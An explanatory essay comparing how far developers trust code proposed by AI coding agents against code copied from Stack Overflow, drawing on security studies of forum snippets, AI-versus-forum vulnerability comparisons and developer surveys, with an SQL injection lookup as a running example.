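# Trust in agent-proposed code compared with code copied from forums

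## Two ways of using code one did not write

Software developers regularly use code they did not write. For years, they commonly searched the web for an example and copied it into their project. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, became the best-known place to look. More recently, developers have begun to work with coding agents, which are AI systems that read a project, edit its files, run commands and ask a person to approve the result. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) note in *From Delegation to Action Approval* that 31% of developers in Stack Overflow's 2025 survey reported using AI agents, and that 59% did in a smaller follow-up in April 2026.

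Either way, a developer becomes responsible for code they did not write and has to decide how much to trust it. Do developers trust an agent's code more than code from a forum? If so, why, and how much of the extra trust is justified? Here, "copied code" means code that a developer pastes into a project from a forum, blog or documentation page. A snippet is a short piece of code that someone has posted as an example or an answer. "Agent-proposed code" is code that a coding agent has written and offers for approval.

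### A lookup with a hole in it

Suppose a website has to show customers their account balance. The program takes the name that a visitor typed and builds a query in SQL, the language in which programs address most databases:

```
"SELECT account_balance FROM user_data WHERE user_name = '" + name + "'"
```

If the visitor types `tom`, the database returns Tom's balance. If the visitor types `tom' or '1'='1`, the first quotation mark closes the name early and the rest becomes part of the command. Since 1 equals 1 on every row, the database returns everybody's balance. This attack is called SQL injection. MITRE, which maintains a standard catalogue of software weaknesses, describes it as the database interpreting a user's input as SQL instead of ordinary data.

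OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet*, a guide from a web-security organisation, recommends a short fix called a parameterized query. The developer writes the whole command first, with a question mark in place of the name, and passes the name separately. The database then searches for a customer whose name is literally `tom' or '1'='1` and finds none.

The fault is a good test case because the unsafe lookup returns the right balance for every ordinary customer, so normal use doesn't reveal the fault. To find it, someone has to read the line and know what is wrong with it, or try a hostile input. The case is also realistic. Unruh, Shastry and colleagues (2017), in *Leveraging Flawed Tutorials for Seeding Large-Scale Web Vulnerability Discovery*, found lookups of this kind in top-ranked PHP tutorials, and eight exact copies of one tutorial's flaw in public projects.

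### The developer copies it

The developer begins with a search. In *Two Studies of Opportunistic Programming*, Brandt, Guo and colleagues (2009) watched 20 Stanford students build a web chat room. Participants typically opened several results in separate tabs and skimmed them. Several judged quality by cosmetic features, such as the amount of advertising or whether the code had syntax highlighting. One avoided pages that advertised "free scripts!", reasoning that most developers do not write like that.

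Stack Overflow gives developers more information for judging the code. They see the question and usually several answers, each with a date, a score based on readers' votes for and against it, and sometimes comments. The answers they reuse do seem to score higher. Chen, Zhao and Meng (2023), in *How Do Developers Reuse StackOverflow Answers in Their GitHub Projects?*, traced answers from 130 discussion threads into Java projects. By score, the median reused answer ranked at the 87th percentile of its thread and the median unused one at the 46th. The score may not have driven the choice, since reused answers were also older and longer. It is also unclear how much a developer can learn from a score about a fault like this one, because a reader who tried the unsafe lookup and got the right balance had good reason to vote for it. A comment may warn of injection, but only a developer who reads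 the comments will see it.

Next the developer pastes the code and makes it fit. The table is named `user_data` in the snippet and `customers` in the project, and the variable names differ too. In 85% of the 430 cases of reuse that Chen and colleagues examined, the developer had changed the code, sometimes only by renaming things. Only 9% were exact copies, and in the remaining 6% the developer took an idea from the answer but no code. Adapting a snippet requires the developer to look at its lines but not to understand them. One of the students whom Brandt and colleagues observed copied four lines while admitting that he did not know what some of them did, deleted two, changed names and values, and tested the result, all in 90 seconds.

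Then the developer runs the program, types a customer's name and sees a balance. Developers sometimes delay even this check. The students usually tested at once when they were learning something unfamiliar, but when they only needed a detail of something they already understood, they typically trusted the pasted code and went on to other work. That code was typically correct, and the problems came from small mistakes in adapting it, such as renaming a variable in one place but not another. The study took place in 2009, and the researchers had told the students to treat the task as a hobby project, so it is better evidence of the steps people go through than of how much risk a professional would accept.

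### The agent proposes it

Developers get code from AI tools in several ways, and findings about one do not necessarily apply to another. With inline completion, the tool shows a suggestion in grey text at the cursor while the developer types, and the developer accepts, rejects or edits it. GitHub Copilot worked this way when Cheng, Wang and colleagues interviewed 17 developers about such tools for *It would work for me too* (2022). In a chat, the developer describes a problem and gets back code with an explanation, but may still have to paste and adapt the code, much like a forum answer. A coding agent works inside the project. Wu and colleagues point out that the developer must then supervise changes across many files, work in several steps and requests for permission, not just single suggestions.

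For the balance lookup, the developer writes a sentence or two saying what the page should show. The agent searches the project and finds the files that handle the database, the account page and the tests. Meanwhile, the developer can watch which files it opens and which commands it runs, or do something else. In Wu and colleagues' survey of 203 people who use coding agents, 57% said they watched the output and intervened when needed.

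While it works, the agent may ask permission to run a command. Deciding whether to allow this is separate from judging the code, because a command can delete data, and reading a file can expose a password, without leaving a trace in the finished code. Of the 105 respondents who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely.

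The agent then edits the database file and the account page and adds a test file. Its variable and table names already match the project's, so the developer has nothing to rename. One of its tests looks up a customer who exists, and another looks up one who does not. Both pass, but neither uses a name with a quotation mark. Because the agent wrote both the lookup and the tests, it can easily overlook the same problem in both. Finally, it asks for approval, presenting a summary and a diff, which shows the lines it has added and removed. In a team, the work may then become a pull request, a proposed set of changes that someone reviews before it joins the main project.

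A developer can approve a change with one keystroke, but to catch the fault they have to open the diff, find one line among changes to several files and recognise what is wrong with it, even though the tests pass. In the same survey, 56% of respondents said they inspected diffs and 38% said they relied on automated tests. Large or multi-file changes were difficult to review for 55%, and 51% found it difficult to spot problems in plausible-looking code. The respondents were volunteers reporting their own habits, so these percentages may not hold for developers in general.

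An agent's diff also comes without votes or comments from strangers. Completion tools lack these too, and the developers Cheng and colleagues interviewed partly made up for it by going to online communities, where they learned from other people's experience with a tool and looked for signals that would help them judge particular suggestions. The agent does offer evidence that a forum snippet lacks, because it has run its code in this project. Many people may have used the snippet in other projects, though, while nobody else has seen the agent's code.

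Forums also contain safe answers, and agents can write parameterized queries. The example uses the same unsafe query in both cases so that only the developer's experience differs.

### Trust and reliance

Work that separates what people believe about a machine from what they do with it usually starts from *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on autopilots, industrial controllers and similar systems. The review defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual stands to lose something. An "agent" is a person or an automated system that acts on someone's behalf, a description that fits a coding agent well. A forum snippet does not act, so the definition has to be extended for copied code. Here, trust in copied code means a person's belief that the code, or its source, will do what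 is needed.

Reliance is the act of accepting code and using it. In the framework that Lee and See adopt, beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to action only if circumstances allow. Workload, self-confidence, lack of time and the effort of using the automation all matter. A developer with little faith in an agent may still approve its change at the end of a long day. Another may think a forum answer is sound but ignore it because adapting it would take longer than starting afresh. A high acceptance rate therefore does not prove high trust, and a survey in which developers express distrust does not show that they reject much code.

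Trustworthiness is how reliable the code or its source actually is, and calibrated trust rises and falls with it. Lee and See draw calibrated trust as a diagonal line on a chart of trust against capability, with overtrust above the line and distrust below it. They add that trust can be more or less specific. This matters because a developer may have strong reasons to believe that an agent's code will run but very little reason to believe that it is secure. A single level of trust in the agent would be too high for the code's security or too low for its other qualities.

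Two errors of behaviour correspond to the two sides of the line. Overreliance means accepting code that should have been rejected or checked further. Approving the unsafe lookup is an example, whether it came from an agent or a forum. Underreliance means rejecting sound code or laboriously rechecking it. Lee and See call the equivalent failures with automation misuse and disuse. Their examples include pilots who trusted an autopilot and did not take over as it crashed their Airbus A320, and paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

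They also sort the grounds for trust into performance (what the system does and has done), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). For code copied from a forum, the score is second-hand evidence of performance, and the prose around the snippet is evidence of process. For code proposed by an agent, passing tests and the developer's memory of earlier sessions are evidence of performance, and the agent's summary of its changes, if accurate, is some evidence of process. Developers therefore weigh different kinds of evidence in the two cases, and there is no obvious reason why they should trust the code equally.

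### What would count as a trust gap

Tests are needed to show whether people trust agent-proposed code and code copied from forums to different degrees. They might trust an agent's change more because it is very easy to approve and its tests pass, or they might trust a forum answer more because other programmers have voted for it. "Trust gap" refers to the difference, if any, in how people treat the two kinds of code, and it can mean any of three measurements.

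- **Stated trust.** Researchers ask developers how likely each kind of code is to be right. This captures the attitude and nothing else, and the answer may depend on whether the question concerns AI in general or the lookup on the screen.
- **Acceptance.** Researchers count the share of each kind of code that developers accept, when the code is equally good. Without that condition, a higher share for the agent might only mean that its code was better.
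- **Checking.** Researchers record the time developers spend reading, or the tests they run, before they decide. A fair comparison has to allow for size, because a change to three files takes longer to read than four pasted lines even for someone who trusts it more.

The three measures can give different results even when a developer is consistent. A developer could rate the agent below the forum but accept more of its code and spend less time on each line.

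A gap in trust is unwarranted only where it exceeds the real difference in reliability for the same kind of task and the same kind of fault. Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of agent-written lookups and 80% of copied ones are safe. A developer who expects exactly these rates has a gap of 10 percentage points in the agent's favour, all of it warranted. A developer who expects 95% and 70% has a gap of 25 points, of which 15 are unwarranted, 5 from overestimating the agent's code and 10 from underestimating the forum's. Lowering this developer's trust in the agent would correct only the smaller mistake. A developer who expects 99% from both has no gap but trusts both too much.

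The same reasoning applies to acceptance, though it is easier to miss there. Suppose researchers show developers one piece of code, tell half of them that an agent wrote it and the other half that it came from a forum, and find that the first group accepts it more often. This preference can be reasonable, although it looks like bias because the code is identical. A developer who cannot judge the code by reading it has good reason to consider its source if one source really is more reliable, and only a preference larger than the difference in reliability would be a mistake. Similarly, a developer may reasonably check code less closely when it has already passed tests, to the extent that the tests would have exposed the fault. The agent's two tests of the balance lookup would not have exposed it.

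## How developers use forum code, and how its faults compare with those of AI code

Developers have reason to trust an agent's code more than forum code only if the agent's code is more reliable, so the comparison starts with how reliable forum code is. Researchers have mostly studied its security, because security faults go unnoticed in ordinary use and software can scan large amounts of code for them.

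### Insecure snippets in Android apps

The best-known figures come from *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?* (2017), in which Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues collected 3,834 security-related snippets from Android discussions on Stack Overflow. A snippet counted as security-related if it called a library for encryption, secure connections or something similar. Reviewers labelled 1,360 of the snippets by hand, and a classifier trained on those labels marked 1,161 of the 3,834, or 30%, as insecure.

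The researchers then searched 1,305,820 free apps from Google Play for copies of the snippets. They found at least one snippet in 200,672 apps, or 15.4% of the total. They found an insecure one in 196,403 apps, which is 97.9% of the apps with a snippet and 15.0% of all the apps.

One snippet accounts for most of this. When an app opens an encrypted connection to a bank, it receives a certificate that shows whether the server really belongs to the bank. The snippet replaces the certificate check with an empty function, so the app accepts any certificate, and an attacker on the same network can pose as the bank. Like the unsafe balance lookup, the snippet works perfectly in normal use. It appeared in 180,388 apps, while all the other insecure snippets together appeared in 43,941, or 3.4% of the apps studied.

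It is less clear that the developers of these apps copied the code from Stack Overflow. Far more apps matched code in a question (198,347) than code in an answer (40,786). The most widespread snippet must have appeared in a question, because only 22,040 apps contained an insecure connection snippet from an answer. Askers usually post code they already have, so they and the app developers may have taken it from the same source elsewhere. Fischer and colleagues say they cannot rule this out but consider it unlikely, partly because snippets with more views also appeared in more apps. The app counts are therefore good evidence that this kind of insecure code was widespread, but weaker evidence that the forum spread it.

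For a developer deciding whether to trust a snippet, the 30% matters more, but it applies only to code that deals with security. The rate for code in general is much lower. *Time to Separate from StackOverflow and Match with ChatGPT for Encryption* (2024) cites a 2019 study by Rahman, Farhana and Imtiaz, who searched 529,054 blocks of Python code from Stack Overflow answers for six insecure practices, including code injection. They found that 3,685 blocks, or 0.7%, contained at least one. The search would have missed other kinds of fault, but most code on the site also does nothing that could make it insecure in these ways.

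These studies are old, and people keep editing the site. In *Stack Overflow Meets Replication*, Jallow and Bugiel (2025) repeated six security studies on a newer copy of the site's data. Four gave significantly different results, including the Python study. The findings of the other two, including the study by Fischer and colleagues, still held. Both concerned the misuse of encryption libraries in Java. Jallow and Bugiel suggest that such faults persist because finding and fixing them takes an expert.

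### Working code and secure code

*How Internet Resources Might Be Helping You Develop Faster but Less Securely* (Acar, Backes and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment, first published in 2016, that comes closer to showing what developers do with bad snippets than counting the snippets does. The researchers recruited 54 people with experience of Android programming, 89% of them students, and assigned each to one of four groups. One group could use only Stack Overflow, another only the official Android documentation, a third only two books, and the fourth anything on the web as well as the books.

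Participants had 20 to 30 minutes for each of four tasks. One task was to move an app to an encrypted connection even though the server's certificate had the wrong name. A developer could solve this securely by making an exception for that one certificate, or insecurely by accepting every certificate. The instructions did not mention security, and the researchers had checked that every source contained a secure solution to every task.

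| Source | Tasks with working code | Secure, as a share of working code | Working and secure, as a share of all tasks | Working but insecure, as a share of all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow | 67% | 51% (18 of 35) | 34% | 33% |
| Books | 66% | 73% (27 of 37) | 48% | 18% |
| Official documentation | 40% | 86% (18 of 21) | 34% | 6% |

The last two columns are products of the published rates. By that calculation, the two groups wrote code that was both working and secure equally often, in about a third of tasks, although the usual summary is that Stack Overflow produces working code and the documentation produces secure code. The forum group got working code in 27 percentage points more of its tasks, but all of that difference was insecure code. People who failed with the documentation mostly knew it, because their code didn't run, while people who used the forum ended a third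 of their tasks with a program that ran but was insecure.

The fourth group is the closest to ordinary practice. Of its 29 working solutions, 19 (66%) were secure, a share not significantly different from the Stack Overflow group's. Its participants visited more official documentation pages than Stack Overflow pages, but often pasted a snippet from the forum as time ran out.

Participants who used code from the forum did not necessarily trust it. They were more likely to rate the books and the documentation as correct than the forum. One remarked, "I know this is a very bad idea", but used the snippet anyway. The setting may have encouraged this, since the app had no real users and time was limited. The 14 current or recent professionals wrote slightly more working code than the others, but it was no more secure.

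### Why insecure answers do well

An insecure answer often solves the asker's problem. According to The Register's *Java security plagued by crappy docs, complex APIs, bad advice* (2017), a news report on a study of Java security questions, some answers told people to get past certificate errors by trusting all certificates. Accepted answers often recommended MD5 and SHA-1, two methods of fingerprinting data that are no longer secure. An asker who follows the advice to trust all certificates sees the error disappear and has good reason to mark the answer as accepted.

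Votes do not reliably steer developers away from insecure code. In *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?*, Chen, Fischer and colleagues (2019) gathered Java security code that appeared more than once on Stack Overflow, and labelled 785 of the answers containing it as secure and 644 as insecure. The insecure answers had an average score of 14, against 5 for the secure ones, and about twice as many views. Of the 536 accepted answers they examined, 45% were insecure, the same share as in the whole sample. The author's reputation was only a slightly better guide, since 26 of the 72 answers (36%) by users with at least 20,000 reputation points were insecure.

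In the Android data of Fischer and colleagues, secure answers scored slightly higher than insecure ones, at 4.8 against 4.4, so a high score is not necessarily a warning sign. Chen, Fischer and colleagues sampled different code, looking only at snippets that people had posted repeatedly. The simplest reading of both studies is that people vote on whether the code worked for them, so a score can be decent evidence that a snippet runs but almost no evidence that it is safe.

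Users earn ten reputation points for each upvote on an answer, which gives them a reason to post the same code under several similar questions. Chen, Fischer and colleagues found an average of 3.8 copies in a group of similar insecure snippets and 3.0 in a secure group. A developer who sees the same code in several answers may mistake the repetition for independent confirmation when one person wrote them all.

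Forum code may also have been copied from elsewhere. *Toxic Code Snippets on Stack Overflow* (2018) describes how people who answer questions often copy code from their own projects or from open-source software, and how these copies can become outdated. One example is a snippet that also exists in Hadoop, a system for processing large amounts of data. Hadoop's developers had since changed their version, so the one on the forum was out of date.

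When someone fixes code on a forum, the fix may not reach people who have already copied the code. Jallow and Bugiel give the example of a snippet posted in January 2013 with three weaknesses. All three were still there in December 2018, but an edit had removed two by July 2020. Anyone who had copied the snippet before that edit still had all three, unless they went back for the update.

Developers can return to a forum answer more easily if they credit it, usually by putting its web address next to the code, but only some do. Several studies trace copying by searching projects for these links, so they miss developers who left none. Others search for matching code, which finds uncredited copies but leaves their origin uncertain, as in the Android study.

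### The signals an agent's answer lacks

The developers Cheng and colleagues interviewed took votes as a sign that other programmers had run the code. One took the asker's acceptance of an answer to mean that the code had worked for at least one person with the same problem. The developers read the discussion to find out why one solution had won and what objections people had raised. They also looked at the author's badges and past answers. One inferred that an author with plenty of badges "probably knows what he's doing".

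The date of a post also matters for security, though Cheng and colleagues do not list it among these signals. An encryption method that was acceptable in 2010 may be unsafe now, and a reader who sees the date can at least question whether the code is still safe.

An agent's proposal has no votes or comments, no asker who has accepted it, and no author with a public record. It also does not show how old the advice behind it is. The developer can ask for an explanation, but it comes from the same system that wrote the code. In a forum discussion, someone other than the author may have found a fault in the code.

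For a developer who wants to know whether code runs, the agent's own trial of it more than replaces a forum's votes and acceptance, which were poor indicators of security anyway. Losing the comments matters more, because they are the one place where a stranger might point out a security flaw. One interviewee said that two or three commenters who specialised in analysing threats could outweigh a thousand votes. Forums do not supply such comments reliably, though. Acar and colleagues examined the 41 relevant threads that their participants had visited. In ten of them, all the ready-to-use code was insecure, and in only three of those ten did anyone discuss the security implications.

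AI tools could show similar signals. In a second study, Cheng and colleagues showed 11 developers mock-ups in which GitHub Copilot displayed how many other users had accepted, edited or rejected a suggestion. Participants generally liked the idea. One said that seeing that hundreds of others had received the same suggestion would "definitely" increase their trust. Another objected that other people's acceptance had nothing to do with whether the code would fail in their own project. On security, the record of votes on Stack Overflow supports this objection. An acceptance count would probably raise trust in code that runs by about the same amount whether or not the code is safe.

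Developers needed time to use the signals that forums provide and AI code lacks, and the interviewees did not entirely regret losing them. One valued Copilot because it spared them opening 50 browser tabs. However, that search had also given the developer a chance to find a second answer that solved the problem differently.

### ChatGPT against Stack Overflow

Hamer, d'Amorim and Williams (2024) made the most direct early comparison in *Just another copy and paste?*. They took security-related Java questions from Chen, Fischer and colleagues' collection and gave each one to a 2023 version of GPT-3.5, the model then behind free ChatGPT. After discarding code that would not compile, they had 108 pairs, each with one snippet from the forum and one from the model. They scanned both snippets in each pair with CodeQL, which searches code for known patterns of error.

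CodeQL reported 248 vulnerabilities in the ChatGPT snippets and 302 in those from Stack Overflow. That is 18% fewer. The abstract gives 20%, which is the result of dividing the difference by the average of the two counts. (The paper's conclusion has the comparison the wrong way round.)

The difference in totals is statistically significant in the paper's test (p = 0.02), but that test treats all 550 vulnerabilities as independent, even though they cluster in particular snippets. One forum snippet had 24. When Hamer and colleagues compared the snippets pair by pair, the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.25). Both sources had a median of two vulnerabilities per snippet.

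A developer about to paste a snippet would mainly want to know whether it has any fault. ChatGPT did slightly worse on that measure, with 87 flawed snippets against the forum's 83. The published overlap implies that both snippets were flawed in 75 pairs, only ChatGPT's in 12 and only the forum's in 8. A rough 95% interval for the true difference runs from 4 percentage points in ChatGPT's favour to 12 points against it.

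The forum snippets and ChatGPT's code differed more in the kinds of fault they contained than in the number. Forum snippets mishandled the starting value of a random number generator 16 times, which can make supposedly secret numbers predictable, while ChatGPT never made this mistake. ChatGPT wrote passwords or keys directly into the code 36 times, compared with 20 times in the forum snippets. A developer who had learned to look only for the typical mistakes of one source would have missed some of the other's.

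Two features of the study's design limit what we can conclude from these numbers. Hamer and colleagues deliberately chose questions about security, and they describe the result as an upper bound for the forum. The scanner's rules also covered general code quality, such as code that can never run, so not every "vulnerability" is something an attacker could exploit. The comparison is also dated, since GPT-3.5 is several generations old and the forum answers are from 2008 to 2017.

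### Newer models and risky functions

Lee, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *Human vs AI*, made a similar comparison at Korea University with GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They worked in C, which has several standard functions that are dangerous unless the programmer takes care. For example, `strcpy` copies text into a block of memory without checking that it fits. Text that is too long overwrites the memory next to it, and an attacker can sometimes use this to take control of the program.

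The researchers chose 113 Stack Overflow questions posted after the models' training data ended, so that no model could have seen the answers. For each question, they took the first version of the accepted answer and had each model write three programs. They then used three scanners to find calls to risky functions and flag those that looked unsafe.

| Source | Risky calls per file | Share of these flagged | Flagged calls per file | Flagged calls per 100 lines |
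|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow | 0.50 | 54% | 0.27 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5 | 2.71 | 34% | 0.93 | 1.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.39 | 42% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.92 | 44% | 0.85 | 1.2 |

The paper reports the calls per file and the counts behind the shares, and the last two columns are calculated from its figures. AI code looks safer than forum code, more than three times as dangerous, or about the same, depending on the column. The models used a given risky function more safely than people did, but they called such functions far more often, partly because their programs were roughly three times as long. Per line of code, the two effects nearly cancel out.

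The length is partly due to the experiment's design, because the researchers asked the models for a complete program, while someone answering on a forum often posts only the lines that matter. They also used each forum answer as it was before anyone edited it, so the comparison leaves out later corrections. The human column is based on only 57 risky calls, 31 of them flagged, so the 54% figure is quite uncertain.

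Lee and colleagues then asked GPT-5 for safer code, and the number of flagged files fell. Files with a flagged `strcpy` dropped from 9 to 2, because the model could switch to a safer function. Files with a flagged `read`, which has no such substitute, dropped only from 13 to 12. How far a developer should trust the model's code therefore depends partly on what they asked for.

### What a fair comparison needs

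In *How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans*, Egli and Balebako (2026) argue that earlier comparisons of human and AI code contradict one another largely because they gave people and models different tasks. In one of their examples, researchers compared more than 500,000 samples, but gave the models a description and an outline taken from the finished human code. In another, people and models got the same instructions, but one person wrote all the human code.

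They propose giving people and models identical instructions and running their code in identical conditions. Researchers should match the people's experience to the model's ability. They should also test whether the code works before scanning it for security, because a program that does nothing useful may easily pass.

Neither comparison with Stack Overflow meets this standard. Hamer and colleagues required code to compile but did not test whether it answered the question. Lee and colleagues compared excerpts with whole programs. Requiring working code also has a drawback, as the Android experiment shows. Working solutions were far more often secure in the documentation group than in the forum group, yet both groups produced the same number of secure working solutions. The requirement still makes sense for studying trust, since developers mostly decide whether to accept code that appears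 to run.

Egli and Balebako tested their method on 13 Python exercises with five OpenAI models, including GPT-5.1, and planned 60 attempts per model at each exercise. Of the 3,900 planned samples, 2,615 gave the right output. The scanner flagged too few security problems to support a conclusion about whether people or models write safer code. The problems it did flag clustered by exercise more than by model, and the human solutions seemed to share them. Those solutions were not typical of human code, since they came mostly from high-ranking competitors on a public leaderboard.

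That pilot dates from late 2025, and Egli and Balebako caution that rapid progress may change the results. A larger problem in applying any of these studies to coding agents is that they all tested models answering one isolated question. An agent can read how the rest of the project handles its database, run the tests and correct itself, and a team can have it run a security scanner. But an agent can also spread a mistake across several files. Its code may be considerably safer than these figures suggest, but comparing snippets does not measure how much safer.

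### How large a trust gap would be warranted

Developers can easily justify trusting an agent's code more than forum code to run, since the agent has already tried its code in the project.

For security, the comparisons support trusting forum code and AI code about equally. Suppose a developer expects 50% of forum answers to security questions to be free of faults, and 80% of a chatbot's answers. In the sample of Hamer and colleagues, about 23% of the forum snippets and 19% of ChatGPT's had no detected faults. By that count, both expectations are much too high, and none of the 30-point gap between them is warranted. Today's models may well deserve more trust than GPT-3.5 did. But the 2025 models in the Korean comparison still had about as many faults per line of code as the forum, so a developer needs evidence about the agent they are using before assuming it has a large advantage.

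What code does is a better guide to its risk than where it came from. Fischer and colleagues classed 30% of security-related Android snippets as insecure, while the search through Python code of every kind found the six bad practices it looked for in 0.7% of blocks. The two studies used different methods, but the gap between their rates is far larger than any difference reported so far between forum and AI code. It therefore makes sense to review a change to a login page more slowly than a change to a date format, whatever the source of the code.

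These findings don't settle the case of the balance lookup, because Hamer and colleagues' scanner reported no SQL injection in either set of snippets and the Korean study looked only at C functions. Length still matters in that case. If an agent's code has as many faults per line as a forum's and the agent writes three times as many lines, the developer who approves the change takes on three times as many faults. A developer who trusts each line equally would then need to do about three times as much checking.

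## What developers say about trusting AI code

Stack Overflow has asked about AI in its annual survey of developers since 2023. Its press release *2025 Developer Survey Reveals Trust in AI at an All Time Low* (2025) reported that 46% of developers distrusted AI's accuracy, up from 31% in 2024. In October 2026, however, the company reported that 87% had some trust in AI's output, "a huge increase from 31% last year". Probably little of that increase came from developers changing their minds, because the company also changed the question.

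### How 33% became 87%

Stack Overflow (2025) asked developers how much they trust the accuracy of output from AI tools. Of the 33,244 who answered, about 33% trusted it (3% highly and 30% somewhat), while about 46% distrusted it (20% highly and 26% somewhat).

A year later, Stack Overflow (2026) dropped the word "accuracy", added AI agents to the question and replaced the scale with statements about when people trust the output. Of the 30,903 people who took the survey, 14,304 answered this question.

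| When respondents trust AI output (2026) | Share |
|---|---|
| When they can easily verify it | 48.0% |
| For many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| For low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| For many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| Not sure, or do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

The 87% is the sum of the first four rows. Someone who "somewhat distrusted" AI in 2025 could have picked the first row in 2026 without changing their mind, since someone who distrusts AI would want to verify its output. The starting figure is also wrong, because 31% was the share who distrusted AI in 2024. The 2025 results show 33% trusting it.

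In both years, the company asked a nearly identical question about how favourably people view using AI in their work, so the answers are a better guide to change. The favourable share rose from 60% to 62%, and the unfavourable share from 20% to 22%. Liking a tool is different from trusting it, but it would be odd for trust to more than double while overall opinion barely moved.

The earlier rise in distrust, from 31% to 46%, looks more reliable. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) says that a neutral option introduced in the 2025 survey shifted some answers. But that option gave people an alternative to saying they distrust AI, so it can't easily explain the rise.

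Attitudes may have softened since then. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports on a survey of 1,100 people in April 2026. In it, 47% strongly agreed that they were concerned about agents' accuracy, down from 57% in 2025. Strong concern about security and privacy fell from 56% to 44%. However, 59% of the people in this smaller survey used agents, compared with 31% in 2025, so a change in who answered may explain part of the fall.

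The 2026 question differs too much from earlier ones to continue the series, but its answers show more about what trust depends on. Almost half of respondents said their trust depended on easy verification, which is sensible if they can verify what matters. For the balance lookup, a developer can easily check that Tom's balance appears. Checking that a hostile input fails is also quick, but only if the developer thinks to try one.

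### Human and AI pull requests

The Stack Overflow figures have no baseline, so they don't show whether developers who distrust AI code also distrust code written by people. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) provided a baseline in *Plausible Is Not Enough* by asking 239 practitioners in 31 countries matched questions about pull requests from human developers and pull requests generated mainly by AI. Most respondents knew both kinds. About 78% had reviewed at least ten AI pull requests, and 49% had reviewed more than 40.

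When asked how much they initially trusted the code to be correct, 64.9% of respondents rated AI pull requests lower than human ones, 24.3% rated them the same and 10.9% rated them higher. The typical drop was one point on a five-point scale. Respondents with more experience of AI pull requests showed a slightly smaller drop, but the relationship was too weak to be sure of. Years of programming or reviewing made no clear difference.

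Respondents also said what would most often satisfy them that they had checked a change enough to approve it. Another question was what they would typically do if one part of a change was probably not wrong but they had no time to verify it.

| Answer | Human pull request | AI pull request |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high initial trust | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Low or very low initial trust | 6.7% | 40.2% |
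| Enough to approve: tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Enough to approve: reviewer has reasoned through the critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| In doubt: block until resolved | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| In doubt: ask for specific evidence | 44.7% | 28.7% |
| In doubt: approve and record the doubt | 19.8% | 5.5% |

Reviewers appear to hold AI code to a stricter standard. When asked directly, 61% said they required more evidence for AI code, 28% said about the same and 11% said less.

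It is less clear that developers check AI code more. They selected about three methods of verifying difficult logic for either kind of pull request. For AI code, they were more likely to run or inspect tests (65% against 52%) and to rewrite part of the logic themselves (21% against 11%). But fewer said they would simulate the code in their heads (46% against 56%), which is somewhat at odds with the larger share who said their own reasoning most often satisfied them. They also ranked running the code higher among their priorities for review time, though a ranking does not show how much time they spend on it.

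These results compare agents with colleagues or known contributors, so they are weaker evidence about forum code than they seem. When respondents judged a human pull request, 78% considered the author's track record and 73% the author's familiarity with that part of the project. They could also ask the author questions, whereas one respondent complained, "With AI-generated code there's no author intent to appeal to". A stranger who answered a forum question in 2014 has never seen the project either, and will not be maintaining it. A developer could therefore trust an agent less than a colleague but more than a forum answer.

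The respondents were also judging changes that somebody else had submitted. For an AI pull request, 58% considered the expertise of the person who prompted the AI important, compared with 32% for the AI tool's reputation. Developers who approve their own agent's work did the prompting themselves, and may rate it more highly than a reviewer would.

### What developers accept as evidence

Rahman and colleagues' respondents considered tests useful for investigating AI code but a poor reason to approve it. Some explained that AI-generated tests could be superficial. That concern applies to the balance lookup, where the agent wrote both tests and neither used an input containing a quotation mark.

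In practice, developers seem to rely on tests. Wu and colleagues cite research by Dhanorkar and colleagues in which developers working with agents found unfamiliar code hard to review and sometimes took passing tests as evidence that it was correct. Forum users behave similarly. The developers Cheng and colleagues interviewed valued signs that a snippet had worked for somebody else. In both cases, the most readily available evidence is that the code works, and developers have to check separately whether it is safe.

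Developers worry about security when someone raises it, but they bring it up much less often themselves. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 64% were very or extremely concerned about insecure generated code. Rahman and colleagues asked in an open question what made AI pull requests harder to approve, and 158 people described difficulties. Of these, 41% mentioned missing knowledge of the project, 29% mentioned code that looked plausible but was wrong, and only 15 people, or 9%, mentioned security, safety or legal compliance. This suggests that security is not the first thing reviewers think of when they explain their distrust. The 9% doesn't measure how many care about security, because some of the others may have thought it equally hard to judge in human code.

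The most common complaint in the 2025 Stack Overflow survey, reported by two thirds of respondents, was about AI solutions that were "almost right, but not quite", and 45% said that debugging AI code took more time. Developers noticed these faults, usually because something did not work. Such experience gives them a reason to distrust AI code in general, but what they learn from it is to check whether the code runs properly. A developer who checks this carefully could still approve the unsafe lookup.

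### Careful reviewers and quick approvals

Wu and colleagues asked about agents' actions as well as their code. Of the careful code reviewers, 61% often approved some type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of everyone else. The difference is small enough to be chance, so being careful with code was little indication of how careful someone was with commands and file access.

The share of respondents who often approved an agent's requests without checking them ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for access to the internet or connected tools. Developers who inspected diffs were more careful about four of the seven types of action, including destructive commands.

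Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This adjustment matters because heavy users probably hear of more problems and also approve more requests.

None of this shows that developers trust agents' code too much. Approving a familiar, harmless command at a glance can be reasonable, and the question did not cover code. But in the same survey, half of the respondents agreed that they sometimes approved agent-written code they did not fully understand, because rewriting it would take too long. 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the amount of code agents produce.

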